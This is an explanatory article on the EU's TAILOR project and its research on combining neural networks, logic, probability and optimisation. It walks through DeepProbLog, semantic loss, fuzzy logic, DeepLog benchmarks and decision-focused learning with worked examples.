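# TAILOR's research agenda on integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning

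## What TAILOR wanted to combine, and why

TAILOR was a network of research centres in artificial intelligence (AI) that the European Union funded from 2020 to 2024 to develop the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. Its full title was Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization. The network's thesis was that AI can become trustworthy only if researchers combine these three techniques, which developed in separate fields. Fredrik Heintz, professor of AI at Linköping University in Sweden, coordinated the project. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, TAILOR had 54 partners from 20 countries, and around 100 other laboratories had joined the network.

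The EU paid €12 million for TAILOR through Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. The project ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024. Some records, such as the University of Bologna's, give August 2023 as the end date because the partners had first planned for 36 months. The University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* and the Italian partner CNR-ILC's *TAILOR* give the later date.

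Heintz's introductory slides, TAILOR (2020), list ten industrial partners, including Volkswagen, Philips, ABB and Bosch. The other partners were mostly universities and public research institutes. The project had a basic research programme, a fund for joint projects and research visits, training and exchange activities, and a research roadmap for 2022 to 2030. Three sister networks (AI4Media, ELISE and HumanE-AI Net) ran alongside it.

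### Learning, reasoning and optimisation

A small delivery depot might receive a pile of delivery notes every morning, some printed and some scrawled. A program would have to read them, work out what the depot's rules require for each load, and send the vans out cheaply.

Reading the notes is a task for learning, which means fitting a model to data. An engineer collects several thousand old notes and their correct text, then adjusts the weights of a neural network until its output matches that text. The engineer doesn't need to write rules describing what a 7 looks like. In TAILOR, learning mostly meant neural networks, though the term also includes other machine learning methods.

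Applying the rules is reasoning, which means deriving conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge by rules of logic or probability. Suppose the rulebook forbids solvents in a van that carries food and requires two people for any load above 30 kg. If a note reads "solvent, 40 kg", the program concludes that the load needs two people and a van without food. It needs no training data to do this, and a person can trace the conclusion to the rules. The program uses probability when the reading is uncertain. If the network gives "solvent" a probability of 0.8, the ban on food applies with probability 0.8.

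Planning the routes is optimisation, which means finding the best choice that satisfies stated constraints. A single van can visit twenty stops in about 2.4 billion billion orders, so the program needs an efficient way to search for a short route that follows the rules on loads and crews.

The depot could buy three separate programs and run them one after the other, but errors in one would then carry through to the next. If the network reads 40 kg as 10 kg, the rule engine classes the parcel as light and the planner assigns one person to it. In an integrated system, information can also travel back to the earlier programs. A rule that every order number must exist in the order book can expose a misreading, and can even help correct the network during training. The network can also learn which misreadings matter from how much worse they make the route.

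### What "trustworthy" meant

Trustworthy AI is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Heintz told Linköping University (2022) that the ethical part is especially hard, and gave the example of justice, which may mean giving everyone an equal share or giving each person what they need to reach the same level. TAILOR split trustworthy AI into six dimensions that researchers could study: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability (together with the reproducibility of results), privacy and sustainability. Sustainability includes the energy use and carbon emissions of the computing itself.

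TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, the project's plan for future research, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's psychological attitude towards a system and is often not rational. Developers can work only on the properties that would justify it. The project's partners also expected some goals to conflict, such as accuracy and fairness. The roadmap reproduces the European Commission's list of seven features of trustworthy AI, which begins with human agency and oversight. None of TAILOR's six dimensions is devoted specifically to that item, although the project's general aim includes the phrase "respectful of human agency".

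These definitions were not settled when the project began. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* reports that Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council, who worked on TAILOR's handbook of terms, acknowledged a lack of common ground in terms and definitions. Anyone testing the thesis that integration produces trustworthy AI must first decide which of the six properties to measure, and how.

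### The argument for integration

TAILOR's *Task 5.5*, a page of the project's working site, contains the fullest statement of the argument. The argument starts from the observation that learning, reasoning and optimisation are the common foundations of AI, yet separate communities have studied them with quite different models.

According to TAILOR, learning on its own has four drawbacks: the data it needs are not always available, its models are black boxes (a person cannot see how they reach a result), they offer little or no explanation, and they do not lend themselves to complex reasoning. TAILOR said that recent successes of deep learning had nonetheless created the "false impression" that data is all one needs.

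Models that rely on reasoning alone are easier to inspect and explain, but the knowledge in them is hard to represent and even harder to acquire. Somebody has to write the depot's rulebook, keep it current and think of the exceptions. A system also can't read handwriting just by following a rulebook.

The argument so far is about ability, and so are the two remarks that TAILOR quoted in support. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that perception works but reasoning is missing, and Steven Walker, then director of the American defence research agency DARPA, complained that training has to cover every eventuality. In the roadmap, the partners made the link to trust by adding that some of the present lack of trust in AI results directly from the massive use of black-box methods that rely only on data. A system that people can trust must therefore be able to learn, reason and optimise,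 and no single approach provides all three abilities.

The argument is weakest on optimisation. TAILOR listed what goes wrong with learning alone and with reasoning alone, but for optimisation it stated only that all are needed. The depot example can fill this gap, because the vans still have no route even with a correct reading and a correct set of rules. This explains why a useful system needs optimisation, but it is less obvious why a *trustworthy* one does, unless safety or fairness is expressed as a constraint that the plan must satisfy.

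TAILOR concluded, in a single sentence, that trustworthy AI "is not possible without an integrated approach" and that integrated systems make it possible to address "many of the requirements" of trustworthy AI. The first claim is much stronger. It implies that every system without integration falls short, however well it is built and tested, so one trustworthy system that relies on learning alone would refute it. The second claim is compatible with such a system. Testing it requires comparing results on the same task with and without integration, to see whether integration brings a measurable gain in explainability, safety or another of the six dimensions. Neither claim implies that an integrated system will automatically be trustworthy.

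TAILOR expressed varying degrees of confidence that integration is necessary. In the official project summary, which the University of Oxford reproduces, TAILOR calls it "clear" that integration is "the only way". AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) carries a notice accompanying the roadmap, in which the partners say they "strongly believe" that integration is necessary. The wording is milder still in the roadmap's detailed discussion of integration, which states that combining symbolic and neural systems "can strongly impact" how well people understand the models.

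### From the argument to work package 4

TAILOR divided its research into five work packages. One covered the dimensions of trustworthy AI, and another, work package 4, covered integration itself. The other three applied both themes to AI that acts in an environment, AI that deals with other agents and people, and tools that let non-experts build AI systems. Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven in Belgium, led work package 4.

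His group made the slogan "integrate learning, reasoning and optimisation" more tractable by asking how to unify representations, the forms in which a program holds what it knows, because the approaches differ most visibly there. De Raedt's 2020 slides on the work package, *TAILOR WP 4*, list five representations: logic, probability, constraints, neural networks and embeddings. In the depot, a loading rule is logic, the 0.8 for "solvent" is a probability, and a van's maximum load is a constraint. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a thing, with similar things getting similar lists, so "turpentine" would lie close to "paint thinner" and far from "bread".

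The slides present logic and probability as ways both to reason and to learn, but neural networks only as a way to learn. That overlap gives some reason to expect that the forms can share a framework. The work package set the demanding standard that a unified representation should preserve the properties of the ones it combines, so that the combined system can do logical inference as pure logic does and deep learning as pure deep learning does. In the roadmap, the partners still asked whether several distinct representations might work better than a universal one, how to divide knowledge between the symbolic and neural parts, and which languages would keep the computation manageable.

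De Raedt limited the scope to the static case: "no time, no action, no dynamics, just like in a database". This covers working out which of this morning's loads may share a van, but deciding what the van should do when a road closes belonged to the work package on acting. Many of the situations in which people worry about trust, such as self-driving cars, involve time and action, so results from work package 4 apply to them only in part.

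The work package concentrated on explainability, one of the six dimensions of trust, on the grounds that the other five require it. It put more weight on explanations in terms of domain knowledge, such as "this drum travels alone because it holds solvent", than on exposing the network's internal computation.

De Raedt also wanted to bring together five research communities, each of which already combined some of the representations.

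| Community | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Deep and probabilistic learning | Neural networks and probability |
| Neurosymbolic computation | Neural networks and logic |
| Statistical relational AI | Logic and probability |
| Constraint programming and machine learning | Constraints with neural networks and probability |
| Knowledge graphs for reasoning | Embeddings, neural networks and logic |

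The work had four tasks. De Raedt led Task 4.1, on integrated representations for learning and reasoning. Michela Milano of the University of Bologna led Task 4.2, which aimed at optimisation programs that use past data to learn parts of the problem (its costs, its constraints) or learn from experience how to search better. Marco Gori of the University of Siena and Bastian Leibe of RWTH Aachen led the two tasks on applications, Task 4.3 on knowledge graphs and Task 4.4 on vision.

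### Knowledge graphs, crosswords and vision

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "turpentine is a solvent" and "solvents are flammable". A program that follows both links can infer that turpentine is flammable. Embeddings let a neural network work with such facts even when some are missing. Researchers had shown that embeddings support simple one-step inferences, but it was unclear how to chain several steps. The goal of Gori's task was to find embeddings that keep as much of the relational information as possible while allowing longer chains.

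Its best-documented activity concerns crosswords. Gori, Marco Ernandes and Giovanni Angelini first described the crossword solver WebCrow in 2005, fifteen years before TAILOR. The University of Siena's *WebCrow 2.0* lists the skills a solver needs as comprehension, extensive knowledge and reasoning. The program interprets each clue, collects candidate answers from sources such as the web and earlier puzzles, weighs them, and enters them into the grid. The grid makes the puzzle interesting for integration because crossing words must share a letter, so a strong answer to one clue can rule out a plausible guess for another.

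On 24 February 2023 the Italian university consortium CINI and the company expert.ai held a two-hour online workshop for TAILOR on WebCrow, a crossword solver. According to SAILab's *TAILOR WebCrow Workshop* (2023), the aim was to present the solver as a candidate for a clear benchmark on which groups could compare neurosymbolic systems (those that combine neural networks with logic-based reasoning). The organisers expected discussion, ideas for better use of ontologies (formal descriptions of concepts and their relations) and new collaborations. *The WebCrow French Crossword Solver* (Angelini, Ernandes and colleagues, 2023) credits expert.ai, rather than TAILOR, with supporting the solver. Four days before the workshop, expert.ai, which co-developed WebCrow, announced in *At the First “AI vs. Human” Crossword Puzzle Challenge* (2023) that the solver had beaten human players in French, English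 and Italian at a festival in Cannes. The win shows that WebCrow is good at crosswords, but not how much the combination of methods contributed, which a benchmark for integration would have to measure.

A taskforce on challenges and benchmarks, with members from Tasks 4.1 and 4.2, addressed the need for such tests. TAILOR's news list for work package 4 shows seven meetings of the taskforce between April 2021 and May 2023.

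Leibe's vision task, Task 4.4, began from a similar gap. Deep learning could already detect what is visible in a scene very accurately, but it was poor at interpreting why something is happening. The task was to connect perception with reasoning, for instance to estimate what a person in a scene intends to do, or to use common sense to tell a real object from a picture of one. It left less of a record than the other tasks. The work package's calendar, *Workshops*, which runs from January 2021 to March 2023, lists three workshops for Task 4.2 alone, two each for Tasks 4.1 and 4.3, and none for Task 4.4. Task 4.4 did take part in general meetings and in one small joint project with Tasks 4.1 and 4.3 in November 2022, on neurosymbolic methods, graph embeddings and language models. Meetings are a poor measure of research, though, and the Aachen group may well have published more than the calendar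 suggests.

### Output

Linköping University announced the roadmap on 30 September 2022. The partners had first sent a questionnaire to the work package leaders, but received too few contributions for a complete document, so they gathered the material in workshops instead. They acknowledged that integrated methods were still some way from practical use. Many approaches did not scale, good industrial data were scarce or closed to academics, and most of the software was academic prototypes too fragile for industry.

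According to CORDIS, the project had produced more than 100 scientific articles by the end of February 2022. More than 50 were "A-level", and more than 14 had authors from two or more partners. If the true numbers are close to those minimums, about one article in seven was a collaboration between partners, a modest share for a network that blamed the state of AI on separate communities. The pandemic explains part of this, since the partners held no in-person project meetings in that period. The figures also cover only the first 18 of the project's 48 months, and they don't measure how many articles combined fields, which a single laboratory can do on its own.

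## Joining neural networks with logic and probability

De Raedt judges a combination of AI methods by whether it keeps the original methods as special cases. Removing the logic from a neurosymbolic system should leave an ordinary neural network, and removing the network should leave ordinary logic. He told Demers (2025), in *Interview with Luc De Raedt*, that one side usually gets lost and "everything becomes neural, or everything becomes logical".

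Before TAILOR began, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) applied the test to three originals (neural networks, logic and probability) in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*. TAILOR's work package 4 later set much the same standard for its unified representations. Probability is included partly because training improves a network by small adjustments. A probability can rise from 0.82 to 0.83, but a value that can only be "true" or "false" cannot change gradually.

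### A logic program with probabilities

A probabilistic logic program combines if-then rules with facts, some of which have a probability of being true. De Raedt's group writes such programs in ProbLog, a language it published in 2007. The usual example is a burglar alarm, and the numbers below are from a 2021 survey by Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, which acknowledges TAILOR's grant and reached its final journal form in 2024.

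```
0.10 :: burglary.
0.05 :: earthquake.
0.30 :: mary_hears.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
mary_calls :- alarm, mary_hears.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma means "and". A burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm. Mary, a neighbour, calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it.

ProbLog calculates the probability of an alarm from every possible combination of outcomes for the uncertain facts. Each combination is a possible world. The program treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts.

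| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | yes |
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | no |

The probabilities of the three worlds with an alarm add up to 0.145, which is also 1 − 0.9 × 0.95. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.3, so she calls with probability 0.3 × 0.145 = 0.0435. If earthquakes made burglaries more likely, the programmer would add further facts and rules to express the link.

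### Networks that supply the probabilities

The figure of 0.1 for a burglary is the same every night, whatever the security camera shows. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) replaced such fixed numbers with the outputs of neural networks and left the rest of ProbLog as it was. In a DeepProbLog version of the alarm, one network reads the video and outputs a probability of burglary, while another reads a seismic sensor and outputs a probability of earthquake. If they output 0.8 and 0.1, the same rules as before give an alarm probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82.

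The rules also help to train the networks. Suppose the videos are unlabelled and the only record is whether each night called for an alarm. The program can still work out how much each network contributed to an error by computing how fast the alarm probability changes when that network's output changes. For the burglary output this derivative is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and for the earthquake output it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The burglary network therefore gets the larger correction, because with an earthquake so unlikely, the alarm depends almost entirely on whether there was a burglary. Standard neural network training then uses each correction to adjust that network's weights. The program can use the same calculation to learn ordinary probabilities, such as Mary's 0.3.

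This design does well on De Raedt's test. Without the networks, it is a ProbLog program. If every probability is also 0 or 1, it is an ordinary logic program. If a user asks only for the burglary output, without using any rule, it is an ordinary neural classifier.

Manhaeve and colleagues introduced DeepProbLog with an experiment on adding handwritten digits. They paired images from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, and labelled each pair with its sum but not its individual digits, so images of a 3 and a 5 were labelled 8. The program contained the rule for addition and a single neural network that gave each image a probability for each of the ten digits. For a pair labelled 8, the program added up the probabilities of the nine combinations that make 8 (0 and 8, 1 and 7, and so on), and training raised that total. Most sums can come from more than one combination, but 0 can come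 only from two zeros and 18 only from two nines.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary image network to take both digit images as input and choose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog performed better, and its digit reader also worked on longer numbers without further training. Recognising digits was already easy in 2018, so the result is interesting because a rule everyone knows replaced labels that people would otherwise have had to write. DeepProbLog came out two years before TAILOR began.

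### The same rule as a penalty

Engineers can also use the alarm rule without building it into the system. Suppose they train a third network to predict the alarm directly from the video and the seismic signal. It outputs 0.3, while the other two still output 0.8 and 0.1. These outputs fit the rule poorly, because the alarm should sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake, and the other two outputs give that a probability of 0.82.

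Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the misfit. The rule holds if there is an alarm and a cause, with probability 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.246, or if there is neither, with probability 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126. The total probability that it holds is 0.372. The penalty is −log 0.372, or about 0.99, and would be zero if the rule were certain to hold. Training adds this penalty to the usual prediction error and adjusts all three networks to reduce the total.

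In this example, the penalty pushes the alarm output up and the burglary output down, since either change makes the outputs more consistent, so it does not identify which network is wrong. Because the penalty treats the three outputs as independent, some of it would remain even if the alarm output were 0.82, exactly what the rule implies. The outputs would then satisfy the rule with a probability of only 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.705.

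After training, the engineers drop the rule and run only the networks. On a new video, the networks might output 0.95 for burglary and 0.1 for alarm, and nothing in the system would correct them. This cannot happen in DeepProbLog, which has no separate alarm network and uses the rule to calculate the alarm probability from the other two outputs. The three probabilities therefore always agree, but they can still be wrong. If the burglary network misses a burglar, the rule gives a low alarm probability because its input was wrong. A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still give right final answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

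Marra and colleagues compare systems along seven dimensions and see a fundamental split between systems that use logic to derive conclusions, which builds the steps of the derivation into the architecture, and systems that use logic to constrain values, which adds the constraint to the training loss as a penalty. When a rule is part of the architecture, a homeowner who no longer wants earthquake alarms can delete one line. Changing a rule that was trained in as a penalty requires retraining, because the knowledge is spread through the networks' weights. However, a system trained with a penalty runs faster because it does no logical inference once it is finished.

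### Degrees of truth

Another of the survey's dimensions is what a number between 0 and 1 means. In fuzzy logic it is a degree of truth, which suits vague statements such as "the room is warm". Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and Garcez introduced in 2016, use fuzzy logic to turn rules into a training objective, replacing "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on the networks' outputs.

Fuzzy logic can combine a network's outputs in several ways. If the outputs for burglary and earthquake are 0.8 and 0.1, "burglary or earthquake" is 0.82 under the product version, 0.9 under Łukasiewicz's version (add the values, up to a maximum of 1) and 0.8 under Gödel's (take the larger). All three are quick to compute because they follow the formula as written, but familiar laws of logic can fail. "Burglary or no burglary" has probability 1, but its product value is 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.84. In Łukasiewicz's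 version, the conjunction of two half-true statements is completely false, as De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. They also object that many systems use fuzzy logic as a convenient substitute for true and false, even where nothing in the problem is vague.

The survey also applies De Raedt's special-case test to 22 systems. According to its ratings, none fully preserves all three of neural networks, logic and probability. Logic Tensor Networks preserve neural networks fully, logic partly and probability not at all. DeepProbLog preserves neural networks and logic fully but probability only partly, because its programs make it hard to spot and exploit the independence between variables that keeps probabilistic calculations short.

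### One formula for both kinds

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, proposed a definition that covers both probabilistic and fuzzy systems. It describes inference as

$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int_{\Omega} l(\varphi,\omega)\; b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)\; dm(\omega)$$

Here φ is a statement, such as "burglary or earthquake", and ω is one way the world could be. The logic function *l* gives the statement's truth value in that world. The belief function *b* gives the weight of that world, usually from neural networks with parameters θ. The integral adds up the product of *l* and *b* over all worlds, and *m* determines how to count them.

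The alarm example has four worlds, so the integral is a sum. The logic function is 1 in the three worlds with a cause and 0 in the fourth. The belief function multiplies the networks' outputs, and the result is 0.08 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.82. A Logic Tensor Network also fits the formula. Its belief function puts all the weight on a single fuzzy world, with values 0.8 and 0.1, so the integral reduces to the statement's fuzzy value in that world.

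The paper lists 26 systems that fit the definition and works through the argument for seven. The definition covers inference but not learning. Finding the single most likely world, rather than a total over worlds, takes an extra maximisation step. The definition also admits systems whose "logic" is a neural network, which the paper acknowledges reopens the question of what counts as symbolic. It therefore gives the field a common description but does not replace De Raedt's test, which many of the systems it covers do not pass. A European Research Council grant, not TAILOR, funded this work.

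### How much the choice of design matters

The same grant paid for DeepLog, a system that can emulate many others, so researchers can change one design choice and keep everything else fixed. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) uses it to repeat the digit-addition task with longer numbers. The table gives the median percentage of correct sums over ten runs.

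| Method | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the architecture, probabilistic | 97.90 | 95.64 | 94.21 | 91.76 |
| Rule in the architecture, product fuzzy logic | 97.87 | 96.08 | 94.06 | 91.72 |
| Rule in the architecture, Gödel fuzzy logic | 64.18 | 36.54 | 4.74 | 0.32 |
| Rule as a penalty, probabilistic | 97.26 | 83.66 | 1.86 | 0.04 |
| Neural network alone | 97.46 | 79.36 | 1.02 | 0.00 |

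With single digits, the rule makes almost no difference. With longer numbers, only two of the five methods keep working. Their accuracy falls about as much as misread digits alone would cause. If 97.9% of single-digit sums are right, four columns should all be right about 92% of the time. The plain network has to learn addition as well as how to read digits, with fewer examples of each possible sum as the numbers get longer, and the penalty helps it only a little.

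Gödel's version fails for a different reason. It takes the larger of two values, so a small change in the smaller one doesn't affect the result, and the network that produced the smaller value gets no training signal.

A second task was to judge from images of the digits whether a completed 4 × 4 Sudoku was valid. Building the probabilistic rule into the architecture gave an average precision of 99.7%, while using the same rule as a penalty gave 52.7%, the same as the network alone. Training took 54 seconds with the rule built in and about 2 seconds for the network alone.

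Both tasks suit the winning design because the rules of addition and Sudoku are exact and cover all the reasoning required. Many useful rules are only roughly true. For example, a paper that cites machine-learning papers is probably about machine learning. Researchers have often used penalties for such rules. Derkinderen and colleagues did not tune the weight of the penalty, and they present the experiments more as a demonstration of DeepLog than as a conclusive comparison of the designs. The rules also had to be written by hand. Some systems learn rules from data, but according to the survey they still need a person to supply templates or a partly finished program.

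### The cost of exact inference

The alarm program has three uncertain facts and therefore eight possible worlds. With 30 facts there would be more than a billion. There are better methods than listing every world, but exact probabilistic inference is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"). #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where any one solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such a method, and finding one would prove that P equals NP, because counting solutions also shows whether any exist. This result concerns the worst case, and exact inference is easy for many individual programs.

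DeepProbLog and DeepLog reduce this computation by compiling the rules once, before training, into a circuit of additions and multiplications that they reuse for every input. The circuit must not count any world twice. Adding the probabilities of burglary and earthquake gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is too high because it counts the world with both events twice. The compiler therefore rewrites "burglary or earthquake" as "burglary, or earthquake without burglary". These two cases cannot occur together, so the circuit can add their probabilities, giving 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Running the circuit backwards gives the derivatives for training. For some rules, however, the circuit itself grows exponentially.

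The original DeepProbLog handled one example at a time on an ordinary processor (CPU), and moving data to and from a graphics processor (GPU) took more time than using the GPU saved. DeepLog turns the networks and the circuit into a single program for PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, and runs many examples at once. The table shows the time per addition query in milliseconds, excluding the one-off compilation.

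| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14 | 0.0109 | 0.00056 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.0413 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.43 | 0.152 |
| 4 | not reported | 196 | 54.0 |

For two-digit numbers, DeepLog on a GPU is about 23,000 times as fast as DeepProbLog. But DeepLog's running time increases 100-fold from two digits to three and about 350-fold from three to four, so better engineering has extended the feasible length of the numbers by only a digit or two.

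*DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) presents the software's public release. Its examples include semantic loss and a reconstruction of Logic Tensor Networks, and users can replace probabilistic logic with fuzzy logic without changing the rest of a model. The release makes the method easier to use, but it repeats the 2025 timings and so adds no evidence about speed.

Demers asked De Raedt about the criticism that neurosymbolic AI may lose both the efficiency of neural networks and the rigour of logic. De Raedt agreed that this was a risk, and that the full combination of logic, probability and neural networks takes a lot of computation. He proposed building systems for specific tasks, and gave the example of a student's neurosymbolic automaton, which is built on a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a sequence.

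For the addition task, Derkinderen and colleagues made the circuit much smaller by rewriting the rule to add column by column and carry. Ten-digit numbers then took 6.1 milliseconds per batch, compared with 5.2 for single digits, and 85% of the sums were right. They caution that not every problem allows such a reduction.

De Raedt's reply is in some tension with his own test. An automaton takes little computation to run because it can express much less than a general logic program, so it does not keep the full expressive power of logic. DeepLog partly resolves this by letting an engineer choose a faster method for one program while staying within the general framework. The engineer has to spot such simplifications, because DeepLog does not yet find them automatically.

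## Joining machine learning with optimisation

A constraint solver needs a complete problem before it can start: the possible decisions, the constraints and the quantity to minimise. Often part of this is missing. A depot, for example, may not know how long a road will take tomorrow, or it may follow a rule its planner has never written down. Michela Milano's task in work package 4 aimed to fill such gaps with learning. A trained model can stand in for a process too complicated to describe explicitly, predict numbers the solver needs, or recover the constraints themselves. In the roadmap, TAILOR took the first two approaches as signs that solvers and learners need tight integration to perform well. It cited one paper for each, from 2017 and 2019, both published before the project began.

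### Writing a trained model into the solver

Engineers often have a simulator that predicts a system's behaviour accurately but is too slow or too complex to use inside a solver. Lombardi, Milano and Bartolini (2017), in *Empirical decision model learning*, proposed training a model on data from the simulator, or from the real system, and making the trained model part of the optimisation problem. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) gives the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

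$$\min_{x}\; f(x,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(x,p)\ \text{for every } j, \qquad p = h(x)$$

Here *x* is the decision, *h* is the trained model, *p* is the model's prediction for that decision, *f* is the cost and the *g*s are the ordinary constraints. Because the solver can use the internal structure of *h*, it can rule out whole groups of decisions without testing each one.

Many solvers accept only linear constraints, and a neural network is not linear. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs y = max(0, z). If z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable *a* reproduce the unit exactly:

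$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le U a, \qquad y \le z - L(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

Suppose L is −3 and U is 5. With a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. With a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0. If z is −1, the solver cannot set a = 1, because y would have to be at least 0 and at most −1.

Each such unit adds a yes-or-no variable, so a network with 100 units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ on-off patterns. Solvers usually avoid trying them all by first letting *a* take fractional values, which quickly gives a limit on how good any solution could be. For neural networks this limit is loose. At z = −1 the true output is 0, but with *a* = 0.25 the constraints allow any y up to 1.25. The slack in one layer carries into the next, so in a large network the limit rules out very little.

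*Boosting Combinatorial Problem Modeling with Machine Learning* (2018) describes an alternative to this kind of translation, in which the solver is given a new type of constraint that represents the learned model directly. The Bologna group had already done this for a computer chip. In *Optimization and Controlled Systems*, Bartolini, Lombardi and colleagues (2012) assigned 240 tasks to the 48 cores of an experimental Intel processor, five to each core. When a core reaches 80 °C, a controller slows it down until it has cooled to 78 °C. The aim was to keep the worst-affected core as close to full speed as possible. A core's temperature depends on its own tasks, its neighbours' tasks and the room, and the controller's reactions make the system very hard to describe in equations.

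The researchers trained a network of 16 units for each core, using 2,600 simulated cases. The average error on new cases was below 5% for every core. With all 48 networks included, the problem had 12,823 constraints and 12,577 variables. After a minute of search, the worst core had a predicted efficiency of about 88%, compared with 78% in a version that had no networks and just spread the heat-producing tasks evenly. In the paper's text, this gain is given as only 6–8%. With a larger share of heat-producing tasks, the figures were 78% with the networks and 41% without them.

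These efficiencies are the networks' own predictions, and Bartolini and colleagues expected smaller gains in simulation. They also noticed that the solver tended to move towards assignments for which the networks predicted poorly. This is a general hazard of the method, because the solver maximises the predicted value and can therefore pick an assignment that the networks overestimate, even if their average error on random test cases is low. The group planned to add the solver's chosen assignments to the training data. Google and two EU projects funded the work, eight years before TAILOR.

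### Training a predictor on its decisions

Some unknowns in an optimisation problem depend on the solver's decisions, as a processor core's temperature depends on the tasks assigned to it. Others are hardly affected, such as the traffic on a road when one more van is sent down it. For these, the usual practice is to train a predictor to maximise accuracy and then pass its predictions to the solver. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting decisions.

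Suppose a van can take route A, which will really cost 10, or route B, which will cost 12. The solver sees only predictions and picks the route that looks cheaper. Regret is the true cost of the decision taken minus the true cost of the best decision:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top x^*(\hat c) - c^\top x^*(c)$$

The true costs are *c*, the predicted costs are *ĉ*, and *x\** is the solver's choice for a given set of costs.

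| Predicted costs of A and B | Squared error | Route chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 and 11 | 3.25 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 5 and 20 | 89 | A | 0 | 0 |

The first predictions are far more accurate, yet they send the van the wrong way. Ordinary training would prefer them.

Regret itself is nearly useless as a training signal because a neural network learns by following slopes, and the slope of regret is zero almost everywhere. If the prediction for A falls from 11.5 to 11.4, the solver still picks B and regret stays at 2. It jumps to 0 only when the prediction drops below 11.

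Elmachtoub and Grigas got round this in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) with a substitute called the SPO+ loss. It doubles each prediction, subtracts the true cost, and measures how far the truly best decision is from the cheapest one under these adjusted costs:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = (2\hat c - c)^\top x^*(c) - \min_x\, (2\hat c - c)^\top x$$

For the first pair of predictions, the adjusted costs are 2 × 11.5 − 10 = 13 and 2 × 11 − 12 = 10. The best route is A, so the loss is 13 − 10 = 3. For the second pair, the adjusted costs are 0 and 28, and the loss is 0 − 0 = 0. Lowering the prediction for A from 11.5 to 11.4 now reduces the loss from 3 to 2.8, which gives training a gradient to use. SPO+ is never smaller than regret, and it also penalises correct choices made by too small a margin. Predictions of 10 and 10.5 pick the right route but still have a loss of 1, because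 the predicted gap is less than half the true one.

The drawback is that training must solve an optimisation problem for every example, on every pass through the data. Mandi, Demirović and colleagues (2019) tested whether this is feasible when each problem is hard, in *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the paper the roadmap cites. They predicted Irish electricity prices and used them to schedule machines at the lowest energy cost. They found that, on small problems, training could use a relaxed version with almost no loss of quality. In this version, the solver may run a fraction of a task.

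The large problems had 200 tasks on 10 machines, and even the relaxed version took 30 to 150 seconds to solve. One pass through the 552 training days would have taken nine hours. The researchers limited training to six hours, enough for 300 to 450 examples. Regret was still between 2% and 23% lower than the best result of ordinary training on each of the five problems. On four of them, it was lower after four hours than after six. No exact solutions were known, so the researchers measured regret on the relaxed problems, and the saving on real schedules could differ. The Flemish research foundation FWO funded the study.

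*Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), ran a broader test, comparing eleven methods, including ordinary prediction, on seven problems. No method was best on every problem, though SPO+ was consistently good. In one experiment, a linear model predicted road costs on a small grid. Ordinary prediction had the lowest regret when the true relationship was also linear, but when it was strongly curved, every decision-focused method except one did better. The decision-focused methods also did clearly better on maps from the game Warcraft, where a network estimated the cost of crossing each square from a picture. But four of them did worse than ordinary prediction on an investment problem with a quadratic limit on risk. The survey also mentions a delivery study with fewer than 200 training examples that found no advantage for decision-focused learning. European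 Research Council, EU and US grants supported the survey, but TAILOR's grant did not.

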